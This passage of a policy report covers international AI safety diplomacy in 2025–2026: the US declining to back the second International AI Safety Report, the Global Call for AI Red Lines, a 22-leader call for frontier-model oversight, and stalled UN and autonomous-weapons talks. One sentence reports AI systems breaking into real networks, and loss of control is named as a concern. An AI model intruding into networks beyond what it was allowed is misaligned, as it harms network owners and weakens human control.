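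Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an expert to advise on the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). China was among them, but the United States was not, although it had backed the first edition a year earlier. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter strongly critical of the decision.

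The US decision not to back the report fits better with a general retreat from international bodies, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before. The newsletter's explanation, that the administration wants no constraints on American companies, is weak because the report makes no policy recommendations and the advisers gave only technical feedback. The decision also came two months before Mythos, so it is little guide to the administration's later views. Still, American officials had raised runaway AI in Geneva and the Chinese had dismissed it, whereas by February 2026 China was backing a report with a section on loss of control and the United States was not.

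### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The dialogues' influence is clearest in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, according to Transformer.

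All four founders of IDAIS signed the Call, as did Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. One of the organisers, Mark Nitzberg, is executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which co-hosted the first dialogue. The organisers mention that top American and Chinese scientists have already asked for specific red lines, presumably in Beijing, to show that the idea has wide support.

The signatories did not specify any red lines. The organisers offer examples without endorsing them, and some concern subjects that the IDAIS scientists avoided, such as mass surveillance and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The organisers warn that the examples may not reflect every signatory's view, so they don't show that the Chinese signatories accepted a ban on state surveillance. Leaving the lines open made it easier to collect signatures, but governments then had 15 months to choose the lines,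 agree on them and set up a way to enforce them.

Washington and other governments have not taken up the red lines. The closest step is a joint call for control of the most advanced models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. Twenty-two leaders supported it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked companies for compulsory testing before release, and asked UN members to consider a new institution that could verify safety and bring governments together when AI reaches certain thresholds. The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

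The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems breaking into real networks, as well as warnings from scientists and technology executives. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hoped the initiative would pressure Trump and Xi before they met that week, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Skupina 22 zemí přijala v OSN deklaraci o regulaci umělé inteligence*. Neither the United States nor China had signed at the launch. China's absence is striking because the leaders wrote that AI must always remain under human control, which is almost the Chinese government's phrase.

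On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, ended a summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him asking them to "begin discussions". He was trying to start negotiations five weeks before the end of 2026, the date by which the Call had asked for enforceable limits.

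French President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to get market access. The IDAIS scientists in Beijing had also wanted to use market access to enforce standards, though on countries rather than companies. Macron could easily have reached this idea without them, since the EU already requires many products to meet its rules before they go on sale.

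Separate talks on autonomous weapons, one of the Call's examples, have also stalled. Guterres had wanted countries to start negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. On 21 November, countries meeting in Geneva agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

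### The UN Global Dialogue

All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners sent more than 1,500 written submissions to the organisers' consultation beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building means help with acquiring the skills, computers and institutions to use AI. Most other groups put safety first.

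Governments had good reasons for this. The United States and China have about 90% of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers, so most other countries could not build a system that crosses the Beijing red lines. A loss of control elsewhere might still harm them, but they can't prevent it at home, whereas they face a shortage of computers every day. The ranking shows what these governments most want from the UN and doesn't mean they oppose red lines.

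Still, the UN dialogue gives the two leading powers little reason to offer restraint in return for support. China is offering poorer countries help with AI through its new World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States sent only a working-level official to Geneva, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. At a Brookings forum later that month, participants doubted that the UN would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. The dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the UN has not yet authorised a third.
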